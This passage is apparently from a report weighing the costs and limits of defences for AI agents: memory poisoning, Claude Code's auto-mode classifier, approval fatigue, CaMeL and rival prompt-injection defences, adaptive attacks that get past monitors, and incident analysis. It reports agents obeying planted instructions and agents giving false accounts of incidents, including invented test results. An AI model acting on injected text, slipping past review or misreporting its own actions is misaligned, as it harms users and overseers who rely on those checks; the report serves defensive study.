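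A company that assumes shared memory will improve results may therefore pay for extra tokens and get less work done. It should test its agents with and without shared memory on its own tasks. These experiments did not include memory poisoning, so even a good result is weak evidence that shared memory is safe when one agent saves a stranger's text and the others read it.

### Missing evidence on commercial motives

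There is little evidence that companies let agents remember and share too much because customers dislike repeating themselves and a single memory store is quicker to build. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents designed to save and recall more freely, in order to do better on long tasks, are easier to poison. But they compared only two agents and did not ask the developers why they chose those designs.

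*MemoryDojo* gives mixed support for a trade-off between usefulness and security. Of the five memory systems tested, Graphiti completed the most tasks and had the smallest share of later tasks affected by ordinary planted text. However, the researchers built the task sequences by joining separate tasks, which may not have required much memory. On questions about old conversations, which did require memory, A-MEM (77%) and Memora (75%) scored highest, ahead of Graphiti (70%), but the planted text affected later tasks most often in those two systems.

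The surveys of deployers don't show why companies chose their memory designs, how many keep one store for all customers, or what separate stores would have cost them. Supplier defaults don't all favour more memory, since CrewAI leaves memory off until a developer turns it on.

### Limiting what a bad note can do

For many jobs, an ordinary database can replace most of the agent's free-form memory. The shop could record each past case as an order number, a complaint type from a fixed list and an outcome. The customer wouldn't have to repeat the story about the kettle, and there would be no field for writing "refund without returns". The agent would lose details that don't fit the form, such as that a customer prefers to be phoned in the evening.

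If the shop does keep free-form notes, it can limit who may write them. The agent that reads emails might propose a note, but only staff or the order system could save one that affects a refund. Reviewing every note would take staff time, so it makes sense to review only those that could lead an agent to move money or release data.

Telling the model not to save memories from outside documents costs almost nothing, but the result depends heavily on the wording and the model. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a simple instruction reduced the rate at which GPT-5.5 saved false memories about its behaviour only from 99.8% to 94.6%. Instructions refined by an automated search reduced it to 1.2%, though attacks adapted to them raised it to 15.2%. For Kimi-K2.6, adapted attacks raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%. Neither set of instructions stopped the models from saving what users directly asked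 them to remember, so deployers have little commercial reason to leave them out.

Scanning text before the agent saves it is less dependable. Dash and colleagues tried four existing detectors. The best caught 68% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text, but it caught only 42.5% of the attacks that looked like ordinary facts, and it needed a second large model. Another flagged more than half of the harmless text, which would make the memory nearly useless.

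Recording where each note came from helps after a false one gets into an agent's memory. The software can label each note with the email, tool or employee it came from, and refuse to let a customer's claim authorise a payment. Keeping the label attached when the agent summarises or copies the note takes engineering work, but it is worth doing because one false note can lead to others. In *MemoryDojo*, agents that carried out a planted instruction sometimes saved a record of having done so, and that record could prompt them to do it again. Deleting the original note would not remove that record.

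Keeping a separate memory store for each customer limits how many people a bad note can affect. The software should select the store using the customer's login, so that the model cannot open someone else's. The shop then has more memory stores to maintain, and the agent can't use what it learned from one customer to help another. Staff could still add useful general facts, such as the kettle's tendency to crack, to a shared store that agents can read but not change. Separate stores won't stop customers from planting false notes about their own accounts.

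Expiry dates limit how long a note can do harm, but customers will have to repeat anything that expires. Without expiry dates, a harmful note may keep affecting the agent's work for a long time. In *MemoryDojo*'s longest sequences, the effect of planted text weakened over time in four of the five systems, but with Letta it still affected around 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. A summary should also inherit the expiry date of the notes it draws on, or each rewrite will keep the planted text in memory longer.

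The shop can test these controls together before launch. It can plant a false refund promise through the support inbox, then start new conversations from the same account and then a different one to see whether the agent uses the promise in either. Staff should then try to delete the note and everything the agent derived from it.

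## Choosing how much the agent may do without asking

A false refund promise in an agent's memory costs the shop nothing if an employee sees the refund and refuses it. But if an employee earning $24 an hour spends one minute checking each of the shop's 10,000 monthly cases, the checks cost $4,000 a month, compared with about $600 for a single agent's tokens. Checking only the tenth of cases with the largest refunds reduces the cost to $400, but leaves the other 9,000 cases unchecked.

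The pressure is stronger for coding agents, which may need approval dozens of times in one task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article Anthropic published about its customers, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and proposed three code changes. An agent that stops for approval overnight does no more work until someone responds.

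Coding agents are also the best-documented case, because Anthropic has published detailed figures on its own coding agent, Claude Code. Those figures apply only partly to an agent that handles a support inbox, because a programmer can usually test and undo a bad edit, while a shop may never recover a wrongful refund.

### Five ways to control an agent's actions

| Control | In Claude Code | Commercial advantage | Main weakness |
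|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves almost every action | Manual mode | None, since the agent waits for each answer | People stop reading the requests |
| A person approves only risky actions | Rules that allow, deny or ask about particular actions | Routine work continues | Someone has to predict which actions are risky |
| A sandbox limits what the agent can reach | Sandbox for commands | No questions inside the limits | New tasks may need wider limits |
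| A classifier, here a second model, judges actions | Auto mode | Long runs without a person | The classifier makes mistakes |
| Nothing | Bypass permissions mode | Almost no interruptions | Almost nothing stops a harmful action |

Deployers can combine these controls. Willison prefers a sandbox because it applies the same limits every time, while a classifier may allow an action once and block it the next time. When auto mode launched in March 2026, he also pointed out that it let agents install a project's listed software packages by default, so it would not stop an attacker who had tampered with one of them.

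Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the commercial objection to sandboxes: someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need network access break the isolation. Even so, a sandbox can remove most interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, in which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

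### What people do with approval requests

Claude Code originally asked for approval by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

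These interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have done so. Interrupting works only while someone is watching, and it can't bring back data the agent has already sent.

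Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission requests. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests start approving them without reading them. The approval rate alone can't prove this, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve most of them too. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, so they don't approve everything, though people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

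Users' settings are stronger evidence that approval was failing. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed tools such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an agent can do almost anything with a Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

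Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff let Codex run every command beginning with "python" without asking. One person had permanently approved a command that starts another Codex agent with its approvals and sandbox turned off.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March as an optional research preview. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but kept it optional for enterprise and API customers to give administrators time to review the change. On 28 September, it became the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations using Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and any administrator can turn auto mode off.

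Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes how the software handles each action:

1. It applies the user's own rules. It ignores very broad permissions, such as one covering all Python programs, while auto mode is on.
2. It allows most file reads, and edits inside the project folder, without consulting the classifier.
3. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and network requests, to the classifier.
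4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic designed the classifier to see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. An instruction hidden in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't use its explanations to get an action approved. A separate check scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

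Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish its changes. The classifier enforces such a limit only while it has access to the message. The limit may be lost if the software drops that message when summarising a long conversation, so a user who needs a guarantee has to write a rule.

In tests before the August change, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic admits that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

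### Comparing people with the classifier

For its main comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the request did not run the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

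The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having these testers review every command as well as auto mode would have stopped only six more.

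Fatigue explains only part of the testers' failure. Even early in a session they blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands, and after 50 or more requests they blocked about 5%. They also had no code or customers of their own to protect, so they had less reason to read each request than a programmer whose mistake could delete the company's database. Some of the 52 actions in Anthropic's earlier test were ones its own employees had refused during their sessions, so people working on real projects do catch some dangerous actions. Anthropic has not published how often they do.

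Programmers working on their own projects might catch more dangerous commands than the testers did, but even if they caught four times as many, they would catch only 54%, and there would still be a gap. But the experiment used clearly dangerous commands, so it is weaker evidence about cases where the danger depends on something only the programmer knows.

Anthropic also compared live sessions from May and June. Among sessions flagged by its safety software, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and might have differed in other ways. The figures also leave out unflagged sessions. If the software flagged auto-mode sessions more readily for minor problems, auto mode's share with serious harm would be lower even if it were no safer.

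Two outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier, and Anthropic used them to strengthen it, reducing the miss rate across Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against Claude models in bypass mode, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. OpenAI's similar check had a larger effect, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. Neither test measured how many of the attacks a person would have stopped.

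### Did Anthropic remove a safeguard or replace one?

Auto mode replaced a safeguard that was barely working for users who had stopped reading permission requests. It also restored some control where users had allowed their agents to run any Python program. But the new default could remove an effective safeguard for users who read every request carefully.

Changing the default mainly affected people who had never chosen a mode, including newcomers, who were the least likely to have turned on full automatic approval. Users who had made bypass mode their default kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch. The change therefore helped the people with the weakest protection least, though a newcomer who started in Manual mode might well have ended up in bypass mode later.

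Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking for clarification, which weakens a safeguard that the experiment did not test. In February, Anthropic called an agent's pauses to ask questions "an important kind of oversight", and found that on complex tasks Claude Code paused more often than people interrupted it. Skipping these questions makes overnight work possible, but Anthropic has published no evidence that they had stopped being useful.

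Nearly all of these figures come from the company that sells the product, and longer runs make the product more valuable. Anthropic advertises that users in auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes for others to review. Those users may have been more productive before they adopted it, and the number of changes doesn't measure their quality. Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Anthropic also stopped charging most users for the classifier's tokens, so they have less financial reason to turn it off.

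Customers wanted longer runs too, but some still wanted checks on sensitive actions. Before auto mode launched, the Nuro engineer had started building a similar tool that approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, because his company considered it too dangerous to skip permissions entirely. The same article describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who still checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

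The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's claim that the classifier is better than the way most people were handling requests, but it doesn't show that auto mode is the most secure design that would still let agents work for hours. To show that, Anthropic would have to compare auto mode with a strict sandbox and a few clear approval requests for the most serious actions. Commercial pressure helps explain why suppliers prefer an automatic check to better approval requests, since even a well-designed request stops the agent until someone answers.

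### What rival coding agents do by default

| Product | Default check on the user's own computer | When it asks a person | Date of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Classifier reviews most commands; the sandbox is a separate setting | After repeated blocks, or when a rule requires it | All plans since 28 September 2026 |
| Cursor | Sandbox where possible, classifier for other calls | When the agent still wants to act after a block | Since 29 May 2026 |
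| OpenAI Codex | Sandbox, usually limited to the project folder, with no network access | When the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox | As of May 2026 |

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. In *Auto-review Run Mode*, the company promotes its classifier as a way to work "for longer with fewer approval prompts". According to *Run Modes*, Cursor withdrew the "Ask Every Time" option for new users a week before it launched Auto-review. New users can get the same behaviour by choosing the mode that runs only commands on an approved list and leaving that list empty, but they are unlikely to think of that.

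Cursor's default adds a sandbox to the classifier, which addresses part of Willison's objection. The agent can still read files outside the project, and the sandbox allows connections to a long list of sites, including GitHub, where anyone can publish. The classifier also runs on a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Small models are cheap and fast, but Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful ones were better at recognising risks and what the user wanted. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval, because each runs on a separate machine.

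Approval requests can encourage people to stop requiring approval. In June 2026 a user complained on Cursor's forum, in *Run mode not respected*, that a request came with a box already ticked, and that accepting the command changed their general setting to Auto-review. This is one person's report. Claude Code offers a similar change openly, with the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" in some of its requests.

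OpenAI had the same commercial incentive and made a different choice. Its Auto-review mode stops to ask a person about 200 times less often than manual approval does, but as of May OpenAI still sent approval requests to the user by default. *Agent approvals & security* describes a default sandbox with network access turned off. *Running Codex safely* shows that OpenAI uses automatic review for its own staff but also requires a sandbox and restricts which sites the agent can contact. A company can therefore use a classifier to make long runs practical and still keep fixed limits.

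Coding agents increasingly act without human approval, but this doesn't show that other business agents are doing the same. Most deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, which is few enough that a person can still read each request.

### How to tell whether an approval step still works

The shop can repeat Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. A manager could add 30 false refund requests to the approval queue over several weeks, with the payment disabled. Some should be obviously false, such as a refund larger than the order, and others should require checking the customer's history. Spreading them across the working day would let the manager compare results from quiet and busy periods. Even if staff catch all 30, they could still be missing up to about 10% of such requests, so the shop needs a larger test before relying on staff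 approval for expensive refunds.

The approval rate can't replace this test, because careful and careless reviewers may both approve 97% of requests. The time they spend on each request is more informative. If reading the customer's claim and the order takes 20 seconds and staff usually approve within three seconds, they aren't checking both. The shop should also look for permanent permissions that staff added to avoid the queue, and count how many refunds reach a person. Claude Code's logs help with this because, since 15 October, they have distinguished the classifier's decisions from those made by permission rules.

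If staff miss many of the false requests, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to help for long. The shop can send them fewer requests by handling simple cases with fixed rules, such as paying small refunds only to the original payment method. Each remaining request should show the amount, the order and the source of the customer's claim, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for them.

The shop can run the same false requests through a classifier, along with a sample of honest ones. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the shop's 10,000 monthly cases, staff would have 40 extra cases a month, or 40 minutes of work at a minute each. If the classifier also caught more of the false requests than staff did, the shop could use it for routine refunds and keep human approval for the largest ones.

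The shop also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. In auto mode, Claude Code asks about certain dangerous deletions and refuses them if nobody replies within two minutes. The shop's software should never treat silence as approval, but it could keep a refund request that arrives overnight in the queue until morning.

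## Deciding how much protection to pay for

Holding a refund in the queue until morning tests a customer's patience only a little. Other protections have larger drawbacks. Extra model calls use tokens and make the customer wait. Engineers have to build and maintain the protection. The agent also fails to finish some legitimate tasks, so staff have to do them, and that expense never appears on the model provider's bill even when it is the largest.

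CaMeL, a defence against indirect prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has all of these costs. Its costs are unusually well documented because researchers often compare their new defences with it.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The first model sees only the trusted request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that sets out every step. The second model reads untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the deployer's rules before each tool call.

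In the online shop, the trusted request would have to be the shop's own instruction to handle each new email under the refund policy, because the email itself comes from a stranger. The first model might write this program:

1. Ask the second model for the order number and the type of complaint.
2. Look up the order.
3. If the complaint is damage and the order is less than 30 days old, refund the original payment method.
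4. Otherwise, pass the case to staff.

Suppose the email hides an instruction to send fifty customers' addresses to an outsider. The instruction may mislead the second model, but that model can't query the database, and no line of the program does so either. The shop could add a rule that order details go only to the customer who placed the order.

The email can still influence which branch the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. A customer who lies about a cracked kettle gets the refund, because CaMeL doesn't check whether the complaint is true. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) also points out that CaMeL assumes the user's first message is harmless. A shop that passed customers' messages straight to the planning model would lose most of the protection.

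### What CaMeL adds to the token bill

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested the CaMeL defence with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks. They report that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence.

The paper's own table gives different ratios. Its medians imply 1.8 times as many input tokens and 2.2 times as many output tokens, while its averages imply 3.6 and 6.1 times as many. The averages are higher because a few tasks used far more tokens than the rest. A deployer pays for all its tasks, so the average is a better guide to the bill than the median.

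The multiple also depends on the model. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that the weaker GPT-4o-mini used 7.4 times as many tokens on AgentDojo with CaMeL as without it (6.09 million versus 0.82 million). A weak model may write more programs that fail and have to be retried, although *AgentSys* doesn't test that explanation.

Designs built on the same idea can differ even more. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They compared it with Fides, a similar design whose code Microsoft publishes, on 17 tasks:

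| Defence | Tokens compared with no defence | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 1.9 times | $5.40 |
| CaMeL, plus a check of the web page's underlying structure | 5.0 times | $11.57 |
| CaMeL, plus checks of the structure and the screenshot | 6.6 times | $18.37 |
| Fides | 29.6 times | $76.07 |

The bills cover five attempts per task and exclude the model that reads the screen, which the researchers ran on their own hardware. Fides costs 14 times as much as CaMeL because it calls the planning model at every step and resends the full history each time, while CaMeL plans once. In a larger test of 60 tasks, CaMeL completed 39 within five attempts and Fides completed 40.

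The added checks were poor value. Foerster and colleagues tested them against fake cookie notices hidden in advertisements, which trick the agent into clicking through to an attacker's site. The structure check caught six of ten attacks and raised false alarms on four of the 17 legitimate tasks. The combined checks caught five of ten more advanced attacks and raised false alarms on three of the legitimate tasks. A company that bought both checks would pay more than three times as much as for CaMeL alone and still miss about half of these attacks.

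### Tasks that no longer get finished

CaMeL's planning model has to finish writing its program before the agent reads the email. If a customer writes "same problem as in my last message", an ordinary agent can look up that message, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the program already includes that step. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures they saw to having to write the program first.

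On AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o-mini from 63.5% to 30.0%, according to *AgentSys*. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports a drop from 57.6% to 38.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both papers promote rival defences, so their authors had little reason to maximise CaMeL's performance. But Peters-Gill and colleagues, who extend CaMeL and include one of its original designers, also found large losses with older models.

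Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance on computer tasks, counting a task as a success if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, CaMeL completed 28% of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without a defence. Repeated attempts are acceptable for changing a font size, but not for issuing a refund, because each attempt could pay the customer again.

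Even these results took a lot of engineering. With generic instructions, CaMeL completed 11 of 60 computer tasks within three attempts. That rose to 35 after the researchers taught the planning model to check the state of the screen before acting and to prepare fallbacks. They compare the effort with building other frameworks for computer-use agents.

### Using CaMeL with several agents

In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a team of agents can be vulnerable even when every agent runs CaMeL. Suppose a reading agent passes the text of an attacker's email to the shop's orchestrator, which pastes it into an instruction to the refunds agent. The refunds agent treats that instruction as a trusted request, so its planning model reads the attacker's words and may write them into its program.

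Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, splits each message between agents into a trusted instruction and a separate package of data withheld from the receiving agent's planning model. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

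The table shows four of those models on a version of AgentDojo that splits the tools among several agents:

| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed: multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
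| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test, so its completion rates cover only the other 45. On a second test, about maintaining industrial equipment, running CaMeL in each agent lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 5.4 percentage points but lowered Fable 5's by 21.4. Newer models' scores generally fall less than older ones', but a deployer can't assume that the drop will be small for its own agents.

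GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence, so adding CaMeL would have lowered task completion by 13 to 21 points without preventing any of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the defence is unnecessary, because large-scale testing with attackers who adapt has broken every leading model it covered. Better models reduce the drawbacks of using CaMeL, but they also make its benefit harder to measure with standard attacks.

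Multi-CaMeL covers only teams in which each agent takes instructions from one parent, so it doesn't extend to a mesh or to shared memory. Engineers also have to document in advance exactly what each tool returns, because the program must handle the result before any model has seen it. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this modest, one-time work. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, worry more about maintaining the rules. They think a large company might have to do this for hundreds of tools, but they offer no measurements.

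### Cheaper defences

*AgentSys* compares many defences on the same tasks with the same model, GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | How it works | Tokens compared with no defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Tool filter | Hides tools the task doesn't need | 0.6 times | 61.5% | 8.3% |
| PIGuard | A small classifier looks for planted instructions | No extra | 43.3% | 0.9% |
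| Progent | Rules limit what the agent may do with its tools | 3.2 times | 63.4% | 7.2% |
| AgentSys | Separate agents read untrusted text, and a model checks their riskier actions | 4.0 times | 64.4% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Plans before reading | 7.4 times | 30.0% | 0.0% |

The token figure for the tool filter comes from *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used the same model. The PIGuard figure comes from *ExpGuard* (2026), which also found that PIGuard added only 0.69 seconds per task.

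PIGuard does very well on token use and speed, but the agent completed about 20 fewer tasks in every hundred with it. If a shop with 10,000 monthly cases lost the same share, and each lost case took $5 of staff time, the shop would spend about $10,000 a month on them, compared with $600 for all the agent's tokens.

Token use and delay don't always rise together. Shi and colleagues found that Progent used 3.7 times as many tokens as an undefended agent but took only 1.2 times as long. Their own defence, Tool-Guard, used 1.5 times as many tokens but took 3.7 times as long. Progent's shorter delay would make it better for live chat, while Tool-Guard would save tokens on overnight work.

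Most of this overhead comes from tasks with no attack, since few emails contain one. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports that its defence raised the average time for such a task from 17 to 38 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

### When attackers adapt

Most of these scores come from fixed attacks that the defence's designers could study. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simple defence called a "sanitizer", a second model that rewrites whatever a tool returns and leaves out anything suspicious. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to zero but also lowered the task completion rate from 83.0% to 74.1%.

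The researchers then attacked their own defence on AgentDojo's chat tasks. They disguised instructions as trusted notes, and if that failed, another model revised the attack up to ten times using feedback from the defence. The attacks' success rate rose from zero to 30%. Against PromptArmor, a rival defence that also uses a model to find and remove planted text, it rose from 8% to 75.5%. In a separate attack that hid its instruction in Braille, the sanitizer flagged the Braille as possibly dangerous but still translated it into English and passed it to the agent.

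Tool-Guard did better, with 2% of attacks succeeding after automated refinement. But that test covered poisoned tool descriptions, not instructions in emails or web pages.

The best argument for paying for CaMeL is that an attacker can't add a step to a program the planning model has already written, however they phrase an instruction. The attacker can only choose among the steps already there, and a deployer can read those in advance. The guarantee depends on the interpreter, though, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current one can miss some indirect ways untrusted text affects a value.

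### Working out whether protection pays

A deployer that wants to minimise its own expected costs should buy protection if:

yearly cost of protection < fall in the yearly chance of a compromise × loss the deployer would bear

Suppose a company's agent handles a million tasks a year at $0.05 each, and protection makes each task 2.8 times as expensive. The cost per task rises to $0.14, which adds $90,000 a year. If protection cuts the yearly chance of a compromise from 3% to 1%, it is worth paying for only if a compromise would cost the company more than $90,000 ÷ 0.02 = $4.5 million.

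Those chances are illustrative, and the answer is very sensitive to them:

| Yearly chance without protection | Yearly chance with protection | Loss above which $90,000 is worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | $1 million |
| 3% | 1% | $4.5 million |
| 3% | 2% | $9 million |
| 1% | 0.5% | $18 million |

A deployer can't take these chances from a benchmark, because an attack success rate describes one attempt and an attacker can send many emails. If each attempt has an independent 8.3% chance of success, as with the tool filter, at least one of 100 attempts is almost certain to succeed. At 0.8%, the chance is still a little over half. Real attempts aren't independent, since an email that fails once will often fail again. Even so, a defence that stops most attacks may barely lower the yearly chance of a successful one against a persistent attacker.

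The $90,000 covers only tokens. Suppose protection also leaves five more tasks in every hundred unfinished, close to GPT-5.5's drop on the industrial test, and each unfinished task costs $5 in staff time. That adds $250,000. If engineers also spend $100,000 worth of time a year on rules and repairs, the total is $440,000. Cutting the chance of a loss from 3% to 1% is then worth the money only if the loss would exceed $22 million.

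The online shop is smaller, with 120,000 cases a year and $7,200 in token costs for its agent. Raising the token costs to 2.8 times that amount adds about $13,000, and five more unfinished cases in every hundred add $30,000. Even excluding engineering costs, the same fall in risk would justify the combined $43,000 only if the shop stood to lose more than about $2.1 million. The shop's own loss could be well below that even in a serious breach, because customers bear much of the harm from stolen addresses.

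The value of a measure also depends on which protections are already in place. If restricting the agent's tools has already cut the chance from 3% to 1.5%, CaMeL adds only the further reduction to 1%. At $90,000 a year, it would then be worth buying only if the loss it guards against exceeds $18 million. A deployer should therefore evaluate the cheap measures first and judge expensive ones by how much they further reduce the risk.

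### What falling token prices change

If token prices fell by 90%, the extra $90,000 would become $9,000, and the loss needed to justify it would drop from $4.5 million to $450,000. Foerster and colleagues expect strong protection to become more accessible for this reason. In the fuller calculation, however, the yearly cost would fall only from $440,000 to $359,000, and justifying it would still require a loss of about $18 million.

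Tokens are already a minor expense for some defences. *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses a model to judge a coding agent's riskier operations on the computer. It adds $0.0036 per task, or $3,600 for a million tasks, but each task takes 108 seconds instead of 60. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that delay rises with the number of output tokens a defence generates. Faster models would shorten that delay, but a lower price per token would not.

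Falling token prices don't reduce the cost of engineering work either, though some defences need much less of it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 22 can run as add-ons outside the agent's main loop, while eight require a new prompt structure and four require a different model. Most of the defences can't handle tasks in which the right next step depends on what the agent reads. Better models may reduce this loss of capability, as the results for GPT-5.5 suggest, but a deployer should test for that improvement on its own tasks before relying on it.

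### Measures that cost little

Several protections need few or no extra tokens and leave most honest tasks unaffected:

- **Read-only access.** Letting the agent draft refunds but not pay them uses no extra tokens, though staff then have to make the payments.
- **Narrow tools.** Limits such as refunding only the original payment method, and never more than the price of the order, hold however an attacker words the email.
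- **Fewer tools.** Shi and colleagues found that hiding unneeded tools cut token use from 0.84 million to 0.49 million, because the model no longer had to read their descriptions. This doesn't help when the attacker wants to use a tool that the task needs, such as the refund tool.
- **Fixed rules.** *AgentBouncer* compared itself with a rule-based defence that had no model cost and added minimal delay. On the simulated retailer that Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested, fixed checks prevented nearly as many failures as a second model did.
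- **Checks only where they matter.** *AgentSys* limits its model checks to actions that change or send something, so reading an order doesn't trigger one.
- **Forms instead of free text.** If customers enter an order number and choose a reason from a list, ordinary code can read the request, and no model needs to see a stranger's text for routine refunds.

These measures also reduce the loss from a successful attack, which makes more expensive protection harder to justify. If the shop caps unreviewed refunds at $50 each and stops the agent after 40 of them, a hijacked agent can pay out at most $2,000 before someone checks its work. CaMeL would have to prevent at least 22 such attacks a year to save the shop $43,000 in refunds.

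## What incident reports show about the causes

Public incident reports can show which design choice let the harm happen, whether a safer option was available and, occasionally, why the company hadn't taken it. Nobody counts the agents that work without trouble, so the reports can't supply a rate of compromise to replace the illustrative yearly chances in the earlier calculations.

### How to read an incident

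Investigators can find the design choice behind an incident by imagining one change at a time and asking whether the harm would still have happened. If an agent deletes a live database, a better model might have avoided the deletion. A login without permission to delete databases would have prevented it, and an undo function would have made it easy to reverse. A deployer has much more control over the login and the undo function than over the model.

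The safer option must also have been available at the time, since almost any harm looks preventable afterwards. The best evidence is that the same company already offered it elsewhere in its product. The outcome alone can't reveal the motive, because a company that left out a check to save money ends up with the same weakness as one that never thought of it. Only a document or a statement from someone involved can show which happened.

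Attacks, accidents and demonstrations should also be counted separately, because a demonstration shows that an attack is possible but not that it has harmed anyone. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) sorted 290 public reports of agents misusing files into three groups: 158 with confirmed harm, 49 with a demonstrated attack, and 83 with a flaw but no demonstrated effect. Counting all 290 as incidents would nearly double the number with confirmed harm.

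An agent's own explanation of an incident is poor evidence of the cause. When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the model generates new text that may not match what happened. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent responded, 68% involved an agent that carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% involved false statements such as invented test results. Logs and company statements are better evidence, although companies have reasons to present events favourably.

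### The Salesloft Drift theft

The largest case was a real attack, and the language model played no known part in it. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other systems, notably Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. The connections used OAuth tokens, which let one program access another without a password.

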